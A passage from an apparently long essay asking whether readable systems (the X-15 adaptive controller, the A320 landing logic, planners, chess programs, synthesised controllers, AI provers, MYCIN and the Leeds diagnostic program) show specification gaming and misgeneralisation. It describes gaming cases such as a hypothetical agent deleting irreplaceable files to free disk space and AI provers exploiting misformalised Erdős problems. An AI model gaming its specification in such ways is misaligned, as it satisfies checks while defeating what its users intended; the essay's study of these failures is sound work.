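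But the measured oscillation was only a proxy for how close the aircraft was to instability. A large, slow command from the pilot could drive the electronics to their limit, and a signal stuck at its limit can't also carry a small oscillation. The gain changer then measured too little oscillation and raised the gain past the stable value. The real oscillation grew until the tail was moving as fast as its hydraulics allowed, and then sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a demand for pitch could also use up all the movement available for roll, which made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. During descent, slack in the mechanical linkages could also hide the oscillation, which kept the gain too high for the thickening air.

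The X-15-3's last flight, on 15 November 1967, began to go wrong a minute after release. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, traced the trouble to a wingtip experiment whose motor arced and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights, but ground control kept to the flight plan. As the nose drifted to the right, a controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape", and thirty-six seconds later Adams reported a spin.

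Adams got out of the spin, but into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the tail back and forth at its maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed. Barshi and colleagues concluded that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small steering rockets, as the procedure required. Barshi and colleagues also blamed managers who had not required tests of the experiment, and a cockpit instrument with two modes that Adams seems to have confused.

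Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation, working from the radio transcript. They assumed that the electrical fault had made one tail surface 80% less effective, but that figure is a guess. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun, and its gain oscillated, but it never recovered from the spin as Adams had. The simulation therefore shows only one way the accident could have happened. A modern adaptive controller survived the same simulated fault. They concluded that it would have completed all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely, but one simulated fault is weak evidence for that. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* with a design that allows for limits on how far the tail surfaces can move, whereas the oscillation in 1967 ran into the limit on how fast they can move.

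The MH-96's failure is the closest to specification gaming of the control engineering failures described here. Its rule was to use the highest gain that kept a measured oscillation small, and when the electronics saturated, it met that condition with an unsafe gain. But it was a very weak optimiser that only turned one number up or down, and it could not have searched for ways to hide the oscillation. The fatal accident also required an electrical fault and several human mistakes.

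Engineers could inspect every part of the MH-96, and they knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Before the first flight, they had seen on a ground simulator that the tail could not keep up with large commands. But NASA found that pilots usually couldn't feel when the gain was wrong and generally failed to notice broken electronic components, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for them.

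Engineers were still trying to understand the accident 47 years later. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) set out to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems had failed. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) reached new conclusions about why the controller had behaved as it did. Each part of the system was readable, but the accident depended on how the parts, the pilot and the ground crew affected one another.

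### The landing at Warsaw

An airliner slows down after landing in three ways. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy the wings' lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The engines reverse their thrust, and the wheels brake. Spoilers at full extension or reverse thrust could be disastrous in the air, so the Airbus A320's computers blocked both until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

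| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear, or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both |
| Reverse thrust | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Wheel speeds on both main landing gears above 80% of a calculated reference speed |

A pilot could understand this table in a minute. The crew had no way to override the conditions for spoilers and reverse thrust, even in an emergency.

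On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but a weather front was passing and they had a strong tailwind. They banked to the right against the expected crosswind and touched down on the right wheels alone, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

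Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheel came down at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the ground, less than the 12.6 tonnes required across the two main landing gears. Even with the wings level, the computers would have blocked the spoilers for about four seconds.

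The alternative condition, wheel speed, should have covered a landing like this one. But with so little weight on them, the worn tyres slid over the water and the wheels did not spin up in time. The designers had provided two signs of being on the ground that looked independent, but in a fast landing on a wet runway neither appeared in time. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not rise until that weight was present.

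The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The training captain and one passenger died.

The investigators gave the main cause as "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew". The crew had not reacted to a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although their instruments displayed it. They continued the landing when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The training captain had left too much to the pilot under test. The investigators also found that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes, that the manual said too little about the extra distance a fast landing needs, and that the tower's wind data were late. They recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override.

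Leyman estimated, partly from guessed figures, that the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, with 55 metres to spare, if the brakes and spoilers had worked without delay. If instead the crew had limited their extra speed to the 20 knots that Lufthansa allowed, it would have stopped at 2,700 metres. These estimates make it hard to blame only the software or only the pilots, and Leyman thought it pointless to look for a single cause.

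The failure at Warsaw was misgeneralisation. It was not specification gaming, because nothing was searching for a high score. People wrote the conditions by hand, whereas software generates some other controllers from a logical specification. The load on the landing gear is a good proxy for being on the ground when an aircraft lands at a normal speed, and Leyman estimated that the logic worked up to 23 knots above normal. Flight 2904 crossed the start of the runway at 29 knots above normal. Someone who knew the wings' lift could have calculated the limit, but it is not written in the conditions. The conditions were straightforward to repair once the accident had drawn attention to them. Leyman understood that Airbus had since added logic to remove part of the lift immediately on touchdown.

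### Whether "misalignment" is the right word

An engineer might object that these were ordinary design errors, and that calling them misalignment would make the word apply to any machine failure. This is partly right, because none of these controllers learned a goal or could have deceived anyone. They provide very little evidence about whether a readable system could come to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, which is what many people who worry about AI have in mind.

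Still, a failure can be both a design error and a misgeneralisation. A typing mistake in the A320's software that delayed the spoilers by nine seconds on every landing would have been a plain bug, and the first test would have exposed it. But the aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had already completed more than 6,700 flights. Its rule for raising the spoilers did what its designers intended in the conditions they had in mind, and failed when the conditions changed. If a neural network had learned from those earlier landings when to raise the spoilers and then held them down at Warsaw, researchers would call that misgeneralisation.

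## Planners, chess programs and synthesised controllers

The people who wrote the A320's landing rules decided in advance what the aircraft would do in each case. Other symbolic programs receive only a goal and search for their own way to reach it. A person can read their goal, rules and data, but nobody chooses the individual steps, so the search can find a route that nobody thought to forbid.

### A planner that frees disk space

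A planner represents the world as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are facts it adds or removes. Deleting a file, for example, requires that the file exists. Afterwards the file is gone and the disk has more free space. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial facts to the goal.

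Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a user who tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape. This would be specification gaming, because the goal mentions only disk space, so deleting a finished paper satisfies it as well as deleting junk. They also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. They reported no runs of either scenario.

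They proposed two kinds of constraint. The first, dont-disturb, protects a statement that is true at the start by requiring it to stay true after every action. A user could protect files with this one:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so every file f must have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with each constraint. If the action would delete paper.tex, which has no copy on tape, the planner can copy the file to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If it finds no safe plan, it refuses the user's order, because these constraints outrank the goal.

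The second kind, restore, only requires a statement to be true again at the end. An agent that searches old mail may have to decompress some files, and a restore constraint requires it to compress them again afterwards. If the goal itself requires a file to stay uncompressed, the goal takes precedence over the constraint.

Both constraints protect only what somebody has written down. Suppose the planner also had an action that emptied a file without deleting it. Emptying paper.tex would free space and satisfy the dont-disturb constraint, since the file would still exist, but the paper would be lost. Weld and Etzioni listed the right way to formalise harm as an open question.

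### Planners that try to leave things as they were

Later researchers did run planners on problems like these. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change a plan makes that the goal did not specify. They suspect that planning researchers had overlooked side effects because people usually design a planning domain by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent other changes. If a household robot's planner has no symbol for a vase, someone reading its plan cannot tell that the robot will knock one over. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future symbolic planners.

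Klassen and colleagues described two borrowed examples but did not run their planners on them: a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to, and Stuart Russell's robot that fetches coffee and kills everyone in its path. They ran the planners on twelve problems in four simpler domains. In one domain, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares.

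An ordinary planner sends the truck straight to the factory, which cuts the animals off from all three places. To get more considerate plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrote the problem. Once the truck reaches the factory, the planner must check off every fact that was not part of the goal. It gets a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed, so the plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest facts. Another version checks off the animals' goals in the same way, with a penalty for each goal that an animal can no longer reach.

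| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

The plan with fewer changes was no better for the animals, and in one floor-tiling problem the result was worse. The ordinary plan changed six facts and blocked nobody's goal, while the plan that minimised changes altered two and blocked one goal. The number of changed facts is a proxy for harm, and it ranked these two plans in the wrong order, so it is hackable in the sense Skalse and colleagues defined.

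The planner that minimised blocked goals left every listed goal reachable in eleven of the twelve problems. But somebody had to supply the list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting those goals might disrupt others that were left off.

### Chess programs and the horizon effect

A planner stops when it reaches its goal, but an early chess program could rarely search to the end of the game. It looked a fixed number of half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, and scored the positions it reached. The simplest score is a count of material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This count is a proxy for the chance of winning.

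Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name horizon effect to errors that arise because a program searches only a limited number of half-moves ahead. A program that is certain to lose a piece may play moves that delay the loss until it lies beyond the last half-move the program searches. The program then scores the position as if the piece were safe, even when the delaying moves themselves lose material.

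An invented position shows the effect. White has a king on b1, a knight on a8, and pawns on f4, g5 and h6. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and a pawn on a7. Each side has 6 points of material, and it is White's turn. Black's rook attacks the knight, and Black can capture it on either square it can move to, so White will lose the knight.

Suppose White's program looks two half-moves ahead, at its own move and Black's reply. After a quiet king move, Black's rook takes the knight, and the program counts a loss of 3 points. But if White pushes the h-pawn to h7, the pawn checks Black's king, and Black has to deal with the check before taking the knight. Black's king takes the pawn, and the program counts a loss of 1 point. White faces the same choice on the following turns.

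| Turn | Balance after a quiet move and the loss of the knight | Balance after a pawn check and the loss of the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 (pawn to h7) |
| 2 | −4 | −2 (pawn to g6) |
| 3 | −5 | −3 (pawn to f5) |
| 4 | −6 | No pawns left |

The program picks the right-hand column three times and then loses the knight anyway, which leaves it 6 points behind with only its king. If it had given up the knight at once, it would have been 3 points behind with three pawns. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells Berliner's own example, in which any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture a white bishop on a4, but a program that looks about three half-moves ahead can go wrong.

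The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its last half-move, it keeps looking at captures until none are left, and only then counts the material. Suppose the last half-move is White's queen taking a defended pawn. A plain count gives White an extra point, but quiescence search includes Black's recapture of the queen and gives White −8.

This does not save the pawns in the invented position. After White pushes the pawn to h7 and Black's king takes it, White is to move and has nothing to capture, so the position looks quiet. Leaving checks and the replies to them out of the depth limit does help. The program can then search past the first check and find that it will lose the knight as well, for a balance of −4, so it gives up the knight immediately.

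Every such rule still has to stop the search somewhere. Berliner blamed the horizon effect on how the stopping rules interact with the scoring. Nearly twenty years later, Tony Marsland still called the effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs (quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki).

The horizon effect is specification gaming, because the program gets the best count it can find at its horizon by giving away pieces it needs to win. A deeper search often helps in chess, although one would expect a stronger search to make things worse if search causes gaming. A search of eight half-moves, for example, would reveal the whole disaster in the table. Extra depth strengthens the optimiser, but it also improves the proxy by moving the count closer to the end of the game.

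Readability helped programmers diagnose the failure. A chess program can print the line of play behind its choice, and a programmer who reads "pawn to h7, king takes pawn, −1" can see that the search stopped too early. But the scoring and stopping rules each look sensible, so reading either one alone would not reveal the problem.

### Controllers that make their environment misbehave

Engineers who want more certainty can use reactive synthesis, in which a program generates a controller from a logical specification, together with a proof that the controller satisfies it. Few controllers can succeed in every environment, so the specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system will succeed". In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) warns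 that a controller can therefore satisfy its specification by forcing the environment to break the assumptions.

A hypothetical robot carries meals through an automatic door that will not start to open while anything is on the mat in front of it. The designer writes, "If the door opens again and again, the robot will deliver meals again and again." Here are three possible controllers.

| What the robot does | Door keeps opening | Meals keep arriving | Specification |
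|---|---|---|---|
| Waits beside the mat and goes through when the door opens | Yes | Yes | True |
| Waits beside the mat and never goes through | Yes | No | False |
| Stands on the mat forever | No | No | True |

The third robot delivers nothing, but it provably meets the specification. The specification doesn't rank the first robot above the third, so a synthesis tool could return either, and one built to favour simple controllers will return the third. As in Dantzig's diet program, the computation is correct and the fault is in the objective.

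The designer could repair the specification by changing the assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) argues that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. The assumption about the door fails this test, because the robot can hold the door shut. "If the mat stays clear, the door will open" passes, because the door can satisfy it whatever the robot does. With this assumption, the third robot violates the specification, since the assumption holds but no meals arrive.

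Another repair leaves the assumption alone and adds a requirement on the controller. Bloem and colleagues list several goals for a synthesised system, of which traditional synthesis achieves only correctness. Another goal is cooperation, which means allowing or helping the environment to fulfil the assumptions where possible. *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an algorithm that, for a widely used class of specifications, produces only controllers that always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. The robot on the mat fails this requirement. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's.

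To spot the loophole by reading, a designer has to connect the specification with the description of the door. The mat does not appear in the specification, and the line about it reads like a description of an ordinary safety feature. Even a designer who reads both carefully might think only about robots that are trying to deliver meals.

### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

The same loophole can appear without any search for a high score. Hardware engineers use programs called model checkers to test whether a chip design satisfies a formula, such as "every request receives a reply", in every possible situation. If a mistake in the design prevents the chip from ever sending a request, the formula is still true and the design passes the check, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

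Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. They tested for vacuity automatically and, when a formula passed non-vacuously, showed the engineer an example, such as a run in which the chip sends a request and gets a reply.

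Even Weld and Etzioni's paper on safe agents contains a vacuous constraint, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They wrote that it stops the agent from changing whether P is true. But by their definition, a constraint protects a statement only if the statement is true at the start. "P and not P" is never true, so the constraint forbids nothing. Two separate constraints, one on P and one on not-P, would do what they intended.

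A vacuous pass is gaming when an optimiser searches for anything that passes the check, as happens in synthesis and with programs evolved against tests. A vacuous pass in a hand-designed chip does not count, because nobody searched for a design that would pass.

### AI provers and wrongly stated theorems

A recent version of this problem involves neural networks. Mathematicians can write a theorem in a formal language called Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. AI systems now write many such proofs. People who know Lean can read both the statement of the theorem, which is the specification, and the finished proof, but they can't read the neural network that produced the proof.

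*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, maintained by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Experts in both Lean and mathematics review each contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalisations, which are formal statements that do not express the intended meaning.

One of them concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. The Lean definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every whole number i. Lean treats every coefficient beyond the highest power as zero, which is even, so no polynomial fits the definition, even though it looks like a direct translation. Any claim about all such polynomials is therefore vacuously true. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the highest power.

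AI provers have exploited errors like this. Problem 918 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems is about colouring the points of infinite networks, called graphs, so that no two connected points share a colour. It asks whether a certain kind of enormous graph exists in which every part of a given smaller size needs at most a countable infinity of colours, meaning as many as there are whole numbers. A draft of the problem in Lean omitted "at most" and so required exactly that many. AlphaProof, a neural prover from Google DeepMind, found a trivial solution to the draft.

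People also found a trivial solution. Commenters on the website that hosts the collection were considering a version in which a part of the graph may leave out connections. Anyone can then choose the required number of points and leave out all the connections between them. One colour is enough for those points, so no graph can meet the draft's condition. Any solver, human or neural, could have found this loophole. The error had already appeared in print, since a 1969 paper by Erdős left out the "at most" that a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal had included.

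A loophole in the wording of Problem 728 allowed a trivial answer that teaches nothing about factorials. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem asks whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! when a and b are each larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n. If a and b both equal n, both products are n! × n!, so one divides the other. The sum a + b then exceeds n by n, which for large n is far more than the chosen multiple of log n.

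The repaired statement adds an upper limit, so that a + b must exceed n by an amount between two multiples of log n. According to a note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the Erdős website still displayed the trivial version. AI also solved the repaired problem, which was hard enough to be interesting. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, wrote up a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's prover Aristotle. This was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

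Aristotle had already proved a version of problem 124 in November 2025. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle found the proof, within hours. In the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, confirmed that Aristotle had solved the problem as Erdős stated it in at least one source. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in an earlier paper, and the proof did not appear to address that one. Because the weaker statement came from Erdős himself, comparing the Lean text with its source would not have revealed the omission.

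### How often wrong statements mislead a prover

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, most of them already solved or simple tests, found at least 14 that did not match their intended meaning. Seven differed slightly from what was intended but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover might get credit for proving too little.

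A mistake that makes a theorem easier also makes a prover more likely to solve it, so successful proofs could include a larger share of weak statements than the full set of theorems attempted. This resembles the optimiser's curse. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, also predicts that misformalised conjectures will be easier to resolve. But it reports that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had resolved and found no misformalisations.

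The same system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved nine Lean statements about Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that these statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the others depended on which mathematical meaning of "density" was used. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

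Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark so that an AI system cannot cheat by changing the question. Their checker compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, rejects any change to the definitions it depends on, and reruns the proof from scratch. These checks cannot show whether the trusted copy means what mathematicians intended. So when software had translated a problem into Lean, Bloom reviewed the translation himself.

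These cases give the diagnostic claim mixed support. When a prover produces a suspiciously short proof, a mathematician can read it, find the condition it exploits and repair the statement, even though nobody can read the network that wrote it. But people had often already read the faulty statement without noticing the problem. Google DeepMind now runs AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, and regularly has automated provers try to prove or disprove statements already in the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations.

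## Medical and commercial expert systems outside their domain

The best-known readable AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which imitated a specialist's judgement in a narrow field such as choosing antibiotics. They mostly applied hand-written rules one after another until they reached a conclusion. They searched far less than a planner or a chess program, so they are a useful test of whether specification gaming comes from search.

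### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. Its rules came from specialists, who either typed in their knowledge themselves or were interviewed by a programmer who wrote it down as rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls this process knowledge engineering. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) describes three parts: one questioned the doctor and recommended a treatment, one explained the reasoning, and one let specialists update the rules.

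*Details of the Consultation System* gives an English translation of Rule 37 from MYCIN's program code. The rule applies when nobody knows for certain what the organism is, and the organism is Gram-negative on a standard dye test, rod-shaped, and aerobic (it grows in oxygen). There is then "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that the specialists chose by judgement.

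MYCIN's inference engine, the part that applied the rules, worked backwards from a goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, and the organism's family would help with that, so it searched for rules whose conclusions were about the family and found Rule 37. MYCIN then prompted the doctor for any missing fact, such as the organism's shape. If the doctor confirmed every condition, MYCIN recorded the family with a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor was only 0.6 sure that the organism was aerobic, MYCIN multiplied 0.8 by 0.6 and recorded 0.48. A second rule that supported the same family with a certainty of 0.5 would close half of the remaining gap to 1, raising 0.8 to 0.9.

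When MYCIN prompted for the organism's shape, a doctor could type WHY, and the program would print Rule 37, the actual rule it was using rather than an explanation constructed afterwards.

MYCIN also worked well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a doctor unfamiliar with its methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts, who did not know that a computer had written some of the prescriptions, rated them along with the treatment each patient had actually received. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN led the best specialist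 by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them.

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, which MYCIN had rules for, so the study could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient with a different kind of problem.

### Cholera and the rusty car

In 1984, the computer scientist John McCarthy described how MYCIN would handle a patient with cholera. If a doctor entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, McCarthy wrote, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die from loss of fluid long before the two weeks were up, and MYCIN had no rules about replacing fluid. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

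Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, liked to tell a story about someone who consulted a skin-disease program about a rusty old car. The user answered its questions about spots and their colour, and the program diagnosed measles. Whether or not it happened, the story illustrates a real weakness, because a program whose rules are all about skin has no rule for checking that the patient has skin.

The same weakness appeared in a trial on real patients in Leeds. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues had built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, and in 1971 they tried it on 304 people admitted to the General Infirmary. The program could choose among only seven diagnoses, so it could not correctly diagnose the eight patients who had something else, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. De Dombal's team counted all eight as errors, along with two patients whose doctors could not agree on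 what to enter.

### The Leeds program in other hospitals

The Leeds program used a table of how often patients with each disease had each symptom, rather than if-then rules. It applied Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities from evidence. For each disease, the program multiplied the share of patients who had it by how often those patients showed each of the new patient's symptoms. It then scaled the results to add up to 100% and printed the probabilities. Anyone who understood percentages could read the table and check the arithmetic.

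In the 1971 trial, the program's top diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. De Dombal then took it to other hospitals. *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, a blog post that quotes a historical account by Lea and colleagues, reports that the program's accuracy fell to 65% at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen in 1976. As the post's title indicates, the drop came from differences between populations and cultures, not from faults in the hardware or software.

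An invented example with one symptom and two diagnoses shows how such differences can do this much damage. In the home hospital, 30% of patients have appendicitis and the rest have harmless pain. The symptom is pain that has moved to the lower right of the belly.

| Hospital | Patients with appendicitis | Symptom recorded in appendicitis | Symptom recorded in harmless pain | True chance of appendicitis, given the symptom |
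|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 30% | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Appendicitis is rarer | 10% | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Doctors record the symptom more freely | 30% | 80% | 40% | 46% |

The program prints 75% in all three hospitals because it uses the home hospital's table in each. Patients in the last hospital have the same diseases as those in the home hospital, but the doctors there tick the box for any pain on the lower right, whether or not it has moved. This difference alone makes the program's top diagnosis wrong more often than right.

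Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 58 tests of diagnostic programs and found this to be a general problem. Two of the studies, both on mental disorders, compared statistical programs with decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions. The statistical programs did best on the patients whose records were used to build them, less well on new patients from the same population, and worst on patients from a different population, where the decision trees outperformed them. Rogers and colleagues attributed this to the source of the programs' knowledge, since most decision trees did not rely on any single group of patients. A person can read both kinds of program, so readability cannot explain why the decision trees did better on a different population.

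Later trials of the abdominal pain program never repeated the first Leeds result. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial in eight British centres, using a new table drawn from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports a test at three Scottish hospitals and concludes that such programs had "no useful role" in diagnosing abdominal pain.

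| Trial | Cases diagnosed by the program | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| Copenhagen, 1976 | Not reported | 65% | Not reported |
| Eight British centres, published 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Three Scottish hospitals, published 1989 | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the 1986 trial, doctors often skipped the program when a diagnosis seemed obvious, and adding those cases back would have raised its accuracy to just over 70%. The trial's figure for doctors covers the first doctor to see each patient, who often had the program's help, while the Leeds figure covers the most senior doctor. Adams and colleagues thought the lower accuracy was understandable because the doctors who examined patients in their trial were more junior than the fairly experienced ones in the original study. If they were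 right, some of the drop came from a change in who collected the symptoms, even where the patients were similar.

Not every program lost accuracy when used outside the region its data came from. *Transferability of Medical Decision Support Systems Based on Bayesian Classification* (Zagoria and Reggia, 1983) used a large database of stroke patients from a distant region to classify the causes of 100 local strokes, and found the results surprisingly accurate compared with doctors' own classifications. The signs of each cause of stroke may be similar everywhere, or doctors may record them more uniformly than they record pain.

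Being able to read the Leeds program's table did little to warn anyone before the program was used elsewhere. Every entry could have been true of Leeds, so someone in Copenhagen would have needed a second table, made from Danish patients, to find the fault. The repair was simple in principle, since anyone could replace the numbers without changing the rest of the program, but the 13-country table did not restore the original accuracy. An amended version of the program reached only 56% to 62% in the Scottish trial.

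The program helped doctors even when it was mediocre at diagnosis. In the 1986 trial, the first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the program was introduced, and among patients who had surgery for appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had already burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Much of the benefit came from the program's standard paper form. Doctors who filled in the form but never used the computer improved from 45.7% to 56.7%. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, complained that the program lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians, and recommended that future work concentrate on the forms and on giving doctors feedback.

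### Rules without reasons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and within a few months was puzzling over one of its simplest rules. As he recalled it, the rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 7 years old (Clancey, 1993). He wrote, "I knew what all the words meant", but he could not see why the rule was correct.

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children aged 7 or under, because the drug binds to the calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently. MYCIN could apply the rule without this fact, but nobody can tell from the rule alone when to make an exception. If a child has a deadly infection that no other available drug will cure, treating it matters more than preventing stained teeth, and a doctor who knows the reason for the rule will break it. The same reason applies to pregnant women, whom the rule leaves out, because tetracycline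 can stain the teeth of the child they are carrying. MYCIN did check for pregnancy, but its developers had to think of that separately because they could not derive it from a rule about the patient's age.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, turned the puzzle into a general criticism of MYCIN. Its rules left out three kinds of knowledge: what Clancey called support knowledge, the facts that justify a rule; structural knowledge, about how the rules relate to one another; and strategic knowledge, about the order in which a doctor would pursue the possibilities. Some of this was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. For example, a rule about meningitis in alcoholics checked that the patient was over 17 just before asking about alcohol. The age check was there so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a reader might take it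 for a medical fact about the infection.

Rule 37 contains a similar condition, that nobody knows for certain what the organism is. This has no bearing on whether the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. It presumably prevents MYCIN from working out the family of an organism that the laboratory has already identified. Someone who wanted to reuse the rule's medical content, for instance to teach students, would have to know that one of its four conditions only controls when the rule is used.

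A person who types WHY learns which rule MYCIN is using but not why the rule is true. Within the domain, a user could rely on the rule without understanding it, because the specialists had already thought about the cases. The missing explanation matters most outside the domain, where the user has to decide whether the rule still holds for an unusual patient and the rule's text doesn't help. The Leeds table had the same gap. It might record that 70% of appendicitis patients had a certain symptom, but not whether the figure was due to the disease itself or to how Leeds doctors asked their questions.

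### XCON at 6,200 rules

MYCIN had roughly 500 rules, and the expert system XCON grew to more than ten times as many. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began XCON in the late 1970s for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts. XCON checked that each list was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. It was probably the best-known commercial success among expert systems.

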